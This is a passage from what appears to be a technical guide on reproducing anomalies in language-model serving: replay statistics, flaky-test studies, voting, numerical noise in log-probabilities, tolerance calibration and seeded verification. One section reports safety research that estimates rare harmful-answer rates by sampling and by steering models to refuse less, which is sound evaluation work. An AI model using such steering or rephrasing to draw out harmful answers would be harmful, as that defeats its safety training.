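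The original anomaly should not count as one of the suspect runs, because it prompted the test and was therefore certain to be included. A fuzzer that tests a thousand harmless traces at a threshold of 0.001 will raise about one false alarm on average, so a long campaign needs a stricter threshold or a fresh set of runs for any trace it flags. When the same prompts run in both conditions, a paired test, which uses only the prompts whose results differ, can detect smaller effects.

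### When the anomaly does not return

An anomaly that does not recur in *n* replays may still have a reproduction rate above zero. An anomaly with rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of not appearing in any of them. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*.

Three clean replays therefore rule out only reproduction rates above 63%, so an engineer who writes "could not reproduce" after three attempts has excluded very little. Ten clean replays rule out rates above 26%, thirty rule out rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%.

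If an event occurs with probability *p* on each independent replay, then a probability *q* of seeing it at least once requires at least ln(1 − *q*)/ln(1 − *p*) replays. For an event with a 1% rate, 299 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while 100 replays give only a 63% chance.

### Measured rerun counts from flaky tests

Software engineers have long dealt with this problem in flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the test suite of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times on each of 23 releases. The runs took about 70 years of processor time. Of 27,026 distinct tests, 62 were flaky. Their median failure rate was 9 in 10,000, although three failed in at least 99% of runs.

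At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 50 reruns have a 4.9% chance of reproducing the failure, and 1,000 reruns have a 63.2% chance. At 1 in 10,000, 1,000 reruns have only a 9.5% chance. Planning is harder when the rate itself is a guess. A single failure in 10,000 runs suggests a rate of 1 in 10,000, but it is also compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 56,000. Kim and colleagues calculate that, to allow for that lower rate, one would need roughly 169,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

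Studies of ordinary software also find that detection grows slowly with more reruns. Kim and colleagues cite figures from the FlakeFlagger dataset, which holds 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects. In that dataset, 10 reruns expose about 26% of the known flaky tests, 100 expose 45%, and 1,000 expose 67%. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) likewise reports that finding half of a suite's flaky tests takes 100 reruns or more. Each tenfold increase in reruns adds only about 20 percentage points because the tests' failure rates are spread over several orders of magnitude. If all flaky tests failed at the same rate, detection would climb steeply once the number of reruns passed a certain point.

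Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) arrived at a lower figure in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*. They ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 Python projects 400 times each, half the time in a fixed order and half in random order, and found 7,571 flaky tests. They estimate that 170 reruns give 95% confidence that an average test is not flaky for reasons other than test order. Every such estimate, including those from 10,000 runs, covers only flakiness frequent enough to show up in the experiment behind it. Here, 200 runs in a fixed order will rarely reveal a test that fails once in 10,000.

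Common practice dismisses failures more readily than a two-thirds vote does. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) describes the usual routine of rerunning a failed test and ignoring the failure if the test then passes. If one clean rerun out of five is enough to dismiss an anomaly, a fault with a reproduction rate of 0.9 escapes dismissal only 59% of the time. Flaky tests can still find real defects. The same paper cites a study of Mozilla Firefox in which users reported far more crashes when developers ignored the failures of flaky tests.

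Most tests in the large system test suite for SAP's HANA database turn out to be at least slightly flaky when repeated often enough. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024) therefore measures a failure rate for each test instead of labelling it flaky or not. The case for measuring how often a language model anomaly recurs is at least as strong, since sampling and rounding give the output more ways to vary.

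### Why replays are not independent

All these calculations assume that replays are independent. Replays of a language model request often share a server, a KV cache, a batching pattern and a particular GPU, and any of these can make them succeed or fail together. Because identical batches produce identical rounding, ten matching results may be no more evidence than one.

Gruber and colleagues split their 200 fixed-order runs into ten batches of 20. Each batch ran without interruption on one machine, and the batches were hours apart and spread across machines. For 28% of the flaky tests, the verdict changed between batches but never within one. Someone who ran such a test 20 times in a row would have seen 20 passes or 20 failures and felt sure of the result. The causes were in the test environment, such as a package that failed to install.

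Moving a replay to another machine can also make the anomaly disappear. Gruber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 315 tests had been flaky on the shared build servers, but only 44 of them were flaky in 100 local reruns.

How often a fault reproduces depends on both the fault and the environment it runs in. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023) ran tests 300 times on each of 16 configurations of processor, memory, disk and network, and found that some tests fail more often when resources are short. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect by accident. When they showed Qiskit's developers their early results, the developers pointed out that the experiment ran more jobs in parallel than Qiskit normally does. Tests were less flaky when fewer jobs ran in parallel. An engineer who wants to study a fault can look for the configuration in which it appears most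 often.

Failures in the FlakeFlagger data clustered even though the machine rebooted after every run. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) found that 75% of the 810 flaky tests they examined belonged to groups that tended to fail in the same runs, with an average of 13.5 tests per group. Two login tests failed in exactly the same 8 runs out of 10,000, each time because a network connection was refused. Because failures can cluster this way, a replay of a busy workload that corrupts six requests should count as one recurrence with six symptoms, not as six recurrences.

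Statisticians often express the loss of information from correlated replays as an effective sample size. If replays come in groups of *m* and the correlation between two replays in the same group is *r*, then *n* replays give about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For example, 200 replays in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 19 independent replays.

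This can invalidate the comparison of rates. Suppose the 30 suspect runs came from three server starts, ten runs each, and all nine anomalies came from one start. If we treat each server start as the unit, one of three suspect starts had anomalies, against none of three in the comparison group, and the one-sided p-value is 0.5. It can also invalidate the 3/*n* bound. If a fault depends on how memory was laid out when the server started, and 30% of starts are bad, then 300 clean replays on one good start show only that this start was good.

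The remedy is to restart the server between replays, alternate suspect and control runs, spread both across machines and times of day, and analyse the results by session. However, restarting empties the cache, and some faults occur only with particular cache contents. To reproduce those faults, the replayed workload has to include the earlier requests that filled the cache.

Hosted models' performance may also vary with the time of day and day of the week, but this is less certain. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the average scores to daily and weekly cycles, possibly caused by server load. If they are right, ten replays run at a single time, such as a Tuesday afternoon,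 do not measure the long-run rate.

The daily rhythm they report could be due to chance, though. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent calls would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.082 even if nothing changed over time. Their percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.083, which is nearly the same. They also tested almost 90 frequencies at the 5% level, which should yield about four significant ones by chance, and they found six. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a different task over five days that included a weekend, and its results stayed relatively stable, although responses came faster at the weekend. Spreading replays over a week is an easy precaution, but the evidence for a daily rhythm is weak so far.

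### Voting on the answer is a different vote

Applications built on language models also use votes to choose an answer, asking the model the same question several times and returning the most common reply. The arithmetic is similar to the two-thirds vote's, but the purpose is different, and the two methods can treat the same fault in opposite ways.

In the problem about baby outfits, all ten trigger runs gave the wrong total of 63. A vote on whether the anomaly recurs would confirm it, and a vote on the answer would return 63. If a fault instead corrupts 30% of runs and the rest are correct, a vote on recurrence will probably dismiss it. A vote on the answer returns the correct total 78% of the time with three runs and 84% with five, so users usually see the correct total. This helps users but makes the fault harder to find, unless the logs keep the minority answers.

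Agreement between runs does not show that an answer is right. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) assigns each question its own probability *q* that a single call answers it correctly. Adding votes makes the majority more likely to be right if *q* is above one half, and less likely if it is below. At *q* = 0.4, a majority vote over three calls is right 35% of the time, and one over nine calls only 27%.

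An average accuracy of 70% might mean that the model answers every question correctly 70% of the time, or that it always answers 70% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest. Voting helps a lot in the first case but not at all in the second. Liu's method distinguishes these cases by calling the model twice on each question in a set with known answers. If every question has *q* = 0.7, both calls will be right for 49% of questions, one will be right for 42%, and neither for 9%. If the errors are completely stable, the shares will be 70%, 0% and 30%.

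To put a number on this, let μ be the single-call accuracy and ν the share of questions for which both calls are right. The variance of a single right-or-wrong score is μ(1 − μ), and it splits into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = (ν − μ²) + (μ − ν).

The term ν − μ² is the variance of *q* across questions, which reflects stable differences between easy and hard ones. The remaining variance, μ − ν, comes from randomness between calls and equals half the rate at which the two calls disagree. Dividing ν − μ² by the total variance, μ − μ², gives the share due to stable differences between questions.

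Two of Liu's settings are close to the extremes. In one, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a sentence answers a question, at temperature 0.2. In the other, Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two questions are duplicates, at temperature 2.

| Setting | Both calls wrong | One right | Both right | Stable share of variance | Measured gain from three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0.2 | 15.5% | 0.6% | 83.9% | 97.7% | 0.01 points |
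| Llama 3.1-8B, temperature 2 | 15.7% | 37.6% | 46.7% | 16.8% | 3.22 points |

Both models got about the same share of questions wrong twice. These made up nearly all of Qwen's errors, so asking again was pointless. Llama's errors varied more between runs, so voting removed some of them. Liu also proves that, for accuracies strictly between 0 and 1, a majority vote of three is certain to be more accurate than a single answer if pairs of answers to the same question with exactly one right are more than twice as common as pairs with none right. This holds for any distribution of *q*. Llama meets the condition, but Qwen falls far short of it.

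The same method works for anomalies if one records whether the anomaly returned instead of whether the answer was right. Suppose an engineer replays 100 suspect workloads twice each, and the anomaly returns in 30% of replays overall. If it returned twice for 30 workloads and never for the other 70, the engineer has found 30 repeatable anomalies and 70 accidents. If it returned twice for 9, once for 42 and never for 49, the data fit 100 intermittent anomalies, each with a 0.3 chance of returning per replay. A vote of ten would confirm 30 workloads in the first case and about one in the second. Two replays per workload can describe the whole collection, but they cannot establish which kind of anomaly any single workload has.

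Liu's calculation also needs independent calls, and one of the experiments deliberately breaks that assumption. For 128 mathematics problems, a cache returned each fresh answer three times in a row. The first two calls therefore always agreed, so the method detected no randomness and predicted that voting would not change accuracy. The measured accuracy with more calls differed from that prediction by up to 0.78 percentage points. The gap is small, but a real cache that stores whole answers would also make outputs look more stable than they are.

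### Rare behaviour that every vote dismisses

A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests will give about 1,000 harmful answers in a million requests. If someone reports one and an engineer replays the request three times, the chance that a two-thirds vote confirms the report is about three in a million. With ten replays, it is practically zero. Dismissing the report as noise may be right if the question is whether the serving engine has a bug, but it is wrong about the model, which really does give the harmful answer and will do so again.

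Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single run misses. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, sampled at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate as Llama in the greedy test, but reached 63.9% with repeated sampling.

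Another language model judged which answers were harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible, and with so many samples even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 5,000, at random, would find at least one "harmful" answer for 86% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The shares are therefore less certain than the number of samples suggests, although errors of this kind would not explain why the models differ so much.

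Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers use importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and draw samples from the altered model. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each occurrence counts as 0.0002, and the average over all samples is 0.0001, the correct rate. An answer's probability under either model is the product of its token probabilities.

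In their tests, this method matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, 500 samples would have less than a 5% chance of including even one answer that rare. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

The rate also depends on the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in 8 million, but 28% for the worst rephrasing. An engineer who retypes a reported prompt from memory may therefore measure a very different rate.

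Other methods estimate how often a behaviour occurs across many possible prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) relied partly on plain sampling, with 100 answers per prompt, or 500 where the behaviour was scarce. By the 3/*n* bound, a prompt with no hits in 500 answers could still have a rate of 0.6%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by breaking the event into stages. A one-in-a-million event could become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also works in stages, through progressively more severe behaviour, but without access to the model's internals. It reports estimates of excessive use of computing resources for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models from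 as few as 200 evaluations. These probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, so they do not translate directly into a rate for real users.

It takes many runs to tell whether a serving fault has changed how often a rare output occurs. If the support agent's refusal rate doubles from 2.4% to 4.8%, an engineer needs about 740 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. If the rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the engineer needs about 18,500 runs per condition.

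## How large numerical noise is in token probabilities

Rounding errors can recur as reliably as faults do, so counting replays cannot always tell them apart. GRIEF's log-probability check is meant to separate them by dismissing a swapped token as noise if its log-probability is within a tolerance, ε, of the leading token's. Zhao and colleagues do not publish their value of ε. To choose one, engineers need to know how much rounding changes the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities in an engine that works correctly.

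### Why the check uses gaps and not probabilities

Softmax gives token *i* the probability e^*zᵢ*/*S*, where *zᵢ* is the token's logit and *S* is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits at that position. The token's log-probability is therefore *zᵢ* − ln *S*. Every token at the position has the same *S*, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

ln *pᵢ* − ln *pⱼ* = (*zᵢ* − ln *S*) − (*zⱼ* − ln *S*) = *zᵢ* − *zⱼ*.

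At a temperature of 1, the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits. Cooper and colleagues use this to recover logit gaps from the top five log-probabilities that an engine stores. If an engine divides the logits by another temperature before it reports log-probabilities, this also divides the log-probability gap by that temperature.

Suppose only two candidate tokens matter, and *z* is the logit gap between them. The first has probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), whose derivative with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small change d*z* in the gap changes the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)d*z*.

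| Probability of the first token | *p*(1 − *p*) | Movement if the gap changes by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.1 points |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.01 points |

A fall in probability from 99.0% to 98.9% takes about the same change in logits as a fall from 50% to 47.5%. This compression near 100% can hide a fault. A fall from 99.9% to 99.0% is less than one percentage point, but the logit gap has shrunk by 2.3, far more than rounding usually causes in the models discussed below. That fall would count as less serious than harmless variation around 50% under a threshold on probabilities.

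### Repeated runs on four accelerators

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the variation directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They used three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and Huawei's Ascend 910.

The experiment used ten randomly chosen questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. Each question ran in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16, with other MMLU questions filling the rest of the batch, and each configuration ran 50 times. The comparison covered probabilities only up to the point where one of the runs first chose a different token.

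The standard deviation and range (highest minus lowest value) of each candidate token's probability were computed over the 50 runs. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% had a range below 0.01%, and about 1% had a range of at least 5%. These figures understate the noise because about 90% of the probabilities were below 0.1, where softmax compresses any change.

Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied most between about 0.2 and 0.8 and much less near 0 and 1. The logits varied by similar amounts at every probability, as the *p*(1 − *p*) rule would predict. Near a probability of 0.5, a range of five percentage points corresponds to a change of about 0.2 in the logit gap.

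The variation was almost the same size on all four accelerators and similar in all four models, though Llama varied slightly less than the rest. Four versions of Gemma3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, also varied by similar amounts. Larger batches produced more variation in every model and on every accelerator.

If logit noise is roughly constant, the positions at risk are those with small gaps, which can be found from a single run. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating a model's sensitivity this way instead of repeating every request. The estimate would still need a measured noise level for the engine.

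They ran each model on a single accelerator in bfloat16, tested no model above 12 billion parameters, and used only English exam questions. Splitting a model over several GPUs could add more variation. Fifty runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 10%, but the range tends to keep growing as runs are added, so more runs could produce a larger movement than any they saw.

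In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger sample. They compared the probabilities that two programs running the same model gave to about 12 million generated tokens. The typical difference between the programs in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), changed by less than a factor of two between uncertain and almost certain tokens, while the typical difference in log-probability changed by a factor of about 320,000. With two candidates, the log-odds equal the gap between their log-probabilities, so the result supports using one ε at every level of confidence.

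### Near-ties and the spacing of logits

Logits stored in bfloat16 have eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values are 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16, 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, and 0.25 apart between 32 and 64. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied 19 open models and found logits on a grid with this spacing. The top two logits were exactly equal at 0.15 to 6.21% of greedy decoding steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%.

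In Yuan and colleagues' example, the gap between "know" and "have" was 0.125 in one run and almost zero in the other. That difference is about one step of the grid, so one step was enough to remove the gap.

Cooper and colleagues measured the gaps and the noise in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using batches of 32 on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The leading token was usually far ahead, with median gaps between 4 and 19. About 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. In this range, the share of positions with a gap below a given threshold was roughly proportional to the threshold.

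Switching GPU types changed the gap by a median of 0.063 in bfloat16. Where the outputs first diverged, the median gap was 0.125. Both figures match bfloat16 rounding steps. A tolerance of 0.05 would therefore be useless for an engine that rounds its logits to steps of 0.125, because it would accept only exact ties and flag all other harmless swaps as faults.

The medians are too low to use as tolerances, since half of all harmless divergences had gaps of at least 0.125. They make a tolerance of 0.5 look plausible for models like these, but the choice depends on the rare large gaps, which a median does not describe.

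### Effects on reasoning, accuracy and length

Small changes in probability can have large effects in reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding, using all 12 combinations of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (2 or 4) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

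The tests were repeated in three number formats, bfloat16, FP16 and FP32. Bfloat16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 stores the fraction in 7 of them and FP16 in 10. FP32 uses 32 bits, with 23 for the fraction. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME'24 and MATH500.

| Measure | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
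| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| MATH500 problems whose outputs diverged | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of first divergence, MATH500 | token 65 | token 395 | token 1,826 |

The paper gives the FP32 divergence rate on MATH500 as 2.2% in its main text but 5.8% in its appendix. Both figures are far below the bfloat16 rate. About 24% of this model's outputs still diverged under FP32 on difficult programming problems.

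The 9% variation in accuracy that the paper highlights is a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24. That benchmark has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the deviation is a little under three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was only 1.04 points even though nearly every output diverged, so most divergences did not change whether the final answer was correct. An engineer who looks only at benchmark scores will miss most of the variation, and on a small benchmark may mistake the effect of rounding for a fault that damages accuracy.

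Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning, varied much less on AIME'24, with standard deviations of 1.71 points in accuracy and 211 tokens in answer length. The difference in length variation is partly due to the test's token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the leading token's probability varied before the first divergence. For the DeepSeek model on MATH500, with a batch size of 8, the average standard deviation was 0.38 percentage points in bfloat16 and 0.05 in FP16. The type of GPU mattered less, with bfloat16 averages of 0.39 points on A100s and 0.36 on L40S GPUs. Going from two GPUs to four usually increased the variation on the L40S but often reduced it on the A100.

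Their results for batch size appear to contradict those of Fu and colleagues. The figure fell from 0.38 points at a batch size of 8 to 0.34 at 32, so larger batches looked slightly steadier. But Yuan and colleagues compared different types and numbers of GPUs at the same batch size, whereas Fu and colleagues kept the hardware fixed and repeated a question in batches with other questions. A larger batch might make results agree better between machines and also vary more from run to run on one machine. Neither experiment gives a general rule for adjusting ε to the batch size.

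### What FP32 fixes and what it costs

More precise arithmetic makes each rounding error smaller, so noise can reverse fewer gaps. Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores most of a model's weights in bfloat16 but does the calculations in FP32. With LayerCast, switching GPU types changed the gap by a median of 0.000018 to 0.000036, compared with 0.063 without it. In bfloat16, 31% to 100% of problems had different outputs on different GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, the highest rate was 0.51%.

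FP32 does not reduce the rate of swaps to zero. The share of positions with a gap below a given size is roughly proportional to that size, so cutting the noise by a factor of ten cuts the number of vulnerable positions by a factor of about ten. Higher precision keeps making swaps rarer, but they stop entirely only if the results become identical to the last bit.

Yuan and colleagues estimate that full FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with bfloat16, and that LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger slowdown. Each token took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long to generate in FP32 with LayerCast as in bfloat16. For Qwen3-14B on an H100 GPU, the time rose from 42 to 547 milliseconds. Modern GPUs have special units for 16-bit multiplication, which FP32 calculations cannot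 use.

Their analysis also suggests a less compute-intensive remedy. Most kernels already add numbers in 32-bit precision, but lose the extra digits when they round their results to 16 bits for the next kernel. Zhu and colleagues built a system called HEAL that keeps more digits at this step while still using the fast 16-bit units. In tests on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems with five models, bfloat16 changed 8.0 to 16.5% of answers compared with an FP32 reference, FP16 changed 3.8 to 6.0%, and HEAL changed at most 0.1%. HEAL took 70 to 120% longer per token than bfloat16.

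ε can be much smaller if both the original workload and the replay run in FP32. With LayerCast, the median gap at the first divergence was below 0.0001, over a thousand times smaller than in bfloat16. Replaying a bfloat16 server's output in FP32 does not justify the smaller ε, because bfloat16 rounding already affected the original output.

### Calibrating ε on known-good runs

The safest way to choose ε is to measure harmless divergences on the engine that will be tested. The procedure has five steps:

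1. Choose a version of the engine that developers trust, and prompts that resemble the real workload in subject and length.
2. List the conditions that may legitimately vary, such as batch size, GPU type, number of GPUs and use of the prefix cache.
3. Run every prompt with greedy decoding under the conditions of the clean replay, and again under each of the other conditions.
4. At the first divergence in each pair of runs, record the gap Δ between the two tokens, using the clean replay's log-probabilities as the check does.
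5. Set ε just above a high percentile of these gaps, and test it on new prompts.

The percentile chosen for ε sets the false alarm rate. If ε is at the 99th percentile, about one in 100 harmless divergences will have a larger gap and look like a fault, so a long fuzzing campaign may need a higher percentile.

Estimating a high percentile takes many observations. By the same arithmetic as for replays, 299 independent gaps give a 95% chance that at least one lies above the true 99th percentile. Gaps from the same prompt under several conditions often come from the same near-tie and are not independent, so it is safer to count prompts as observations than pairs of runs.

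In this invented example, an engineer collects the first divergence from each of 400 prompts, on an engine whose logits can only take values spaced 0.125 apart.

| Gap Δ | Divergences | Share with this gap or a smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 30.0% |
| 0.125 | 180 | 75.0% |
| 0.25 | 70 | 92.5% |
| 0.375 | 20 | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 99.25% |
| 0.625 | 2 | 99.75% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 100% |

ε needs to be above the 99th percentile, 0.5, because GRIEF's check requires Δ to be smaller than ε. At ε = 0.5, the check would report the seven divergences at 0.5 and the three above it, a false alarm rate of 2.5%. At ε = 0.55, it reports only three of the 400, or 0.75%. Because the divergences fall on a grid, any ε above 0.5 and up to 0.625 gives the same result.

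With ε = 0.55, the check accepts a swapped token if its probability in the replay is more than 58% of the top token's. Calibrating ε cannot reveal faults that swap only such tokens, because ε must be large enough to accept harmless swaps too.

Engineers who test individual GPU kernels also have to choose how much numerical error to tolerate. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, recorded the largest error in each passing test of a correct kernel and set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. Many of the hand-picked tolerances were over 100 times larger. The new tolerances raised detection from 73.2% to 82.4% of 2,467 tests on faulty kernels, but also raised false alarms from none to 20 in 1,882 tests on correct kernels (1.1%).

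Sarkar did not validate the tolerances on separate runs and used only one GPU model, so the false alarm rate could be higher on other runs or GPUs. The experiment also measured errors in single kernels, so neither the 95th percentile nor the factor of 1.5 carries over directly to token probabilities. It does show how much a generous tolerance can miss. *TAO* (2025), which checks neural network calculations run on other people's hardware, calibrates error percentiles for each operation and keeps the largest value found across inputs and devices. That should reduce false alarms on unfamiliar hardware, but it makes the tolerance for every device as loose as the noisiest one requires.

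### Long answers need their own calibration

If rounding swaps each token with probability *f*, an answer of *L* tokens diverges with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*L*. Cooper and colleagues estimated *f* as half the chance that the noise is larger than the gap between two tokens, because only noise in one direction can reverse their order. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured divergence rates, which is fairly close given that those rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

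As a rough illustration, suppose that noise always moves the gap by 0.063 and that 0.63% of positions have a smaller gap. Then *f* is about 0.3%. A 30-token answer diverges about 9% of the time, a 100-token answer 27%, and a 1,000-token answer 96%. If 0.75% of harmless divergences exceed ε, the check wrongly flags about 0.07% of the 30-token answers and 0.7% of the 1,000-token answers. An engineer who calibrates on short answers will therefore underestimate how many false reports long answers produce.

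The gap between the top two candidate tokens may also be different in long answers. Yuan and colleagues found that the top two were often very close in reasoning models, and Zhu and colleagues point out that errors in earlier tokens reach later ones through the KV cache. First divergences are little help in measuring noise at late positions, because they usually happen early. In Cooper and colleagues' bfloat16 runs, they came after 65 to 208 tokens on average, so even a calibration set of 10,000-token answers mostly measures the noise near the beginning.

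Researchers can measure noise at later positions with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed text and recording the probabilities it gives at each step. This keeps two configurations on the same text even where they would have chosen different tokens. However, the engine may process a fixed text in parallel, as it does a prompt, using different kernels from those that generate one token at a time. The measured noise then includes the difference between the two methods.

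### Mixture-of-experts models have larger outliers

Rounding can also change which experts (sub-networks) a mixture-of-experts model uses for a token. Each expert is either used or not, so a tiny difference in the routing scores can send the token to a different expert and change its logits by much more than rounding alone would.

Yu and colleagues compared one such model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, with Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. They recorded up to 256 log-probabilities at each of 6,000 positions in both vLLM and the Transformers library, using bfloat16 in each, and calculated how much the two programs' values differed.

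| Difference between the two programs | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| 99th percentile | 0.250 | 1.144 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.312 | 2.062 |
| Largest | 1.00 | 10.47 |
| Share above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |

These figures are changes in the log-probabilities of single tokens, not values of ε, and the gap between two tokens can change by more or less than either figure. They still show that a tolerance chosen for the dense model would be far too strict for the other model. Raising ε to 2 would avoid most of the false alarms but would also miss more real faults.

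The two programs chose the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. The standard deviation was 0.240 at those positions and 0.457 where the choices differed in seven or more layers. Routing therefore explains part of the noise, but even when the current token was routed identically, the standard deviation was three times that of the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that some of the rest may come from differences in how earlier tokens were routed, since these affect later tokens. They did not test this by forcing both programs to use the same experts throughout. They also compared only one model of each kind, which is too few to establish how much noisier mixture-of-experts models are in general.

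## Experiments with faults planted on purpose

Runs of a correct engine show how often a test raises false alarms, but not how many real faults it misses. To measure both, researchers break a system in a known way and run the test on the broken and intact versions. *DiFR*, a November 2025 paper by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, reports many such experiments. Its main method, Token-DiFR, compares each token of a suspect output with the token a trusted copy of the model would have picked using the same random numbers.

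### Repeating the random draw

GRIEF's log-probability check gives wrong results when the original run sampled its tokens at random, because a greedy replay then differs from that run even without a bug. Token-DiFR avoids this by repeating the same random draw.

vLLM and most other modern engines draw tokens with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the sampler generates a random number *gᵢ*, multiplies it by the temperature *T* and adds the result to the logit *zᵢ*. It then picks the token with the largest sum, *zᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*. To generate *gᵢ*, it can take a number *u* drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln *u*), which follows what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution. About 90% of the results lie between −1.1 and 3.

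The trick picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. At temperature 1, picking the largest *zᵢ* + *gᵢ* is the same as picking the smallest (−ln *uᵢ*)/e^*zᵢ*. That quantity behaves like the waiting time for a random event with average rate e^*zᵢ*. Among several such events, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

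A verifier who knows the seed can regenerate the same random numbers. Suppose the customer-support agent runs at temperature 1 and the seed gives *u* = 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50 for its three candidates.

| Candidate | Logit | Gumbel number | Sum | Score if the server returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | −0.19 | 2.31 | 0.19 |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| `deny_request` | −1.0 | 0.37 | −0.63 | 3.13 |

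The trusted copy picks `ask_clarify`. A returned token's score is the winning sum minus that token's own sum, which Karvonen and colleagues call the post-Gumbel logit difference. If the server returned `lookup_order`, the score is 0.19, which a small difference in the logits could explain. A score of 3.13 for `deny_request` is much harder to attribute to rounding, even though another seed could have produced that token legitimately.

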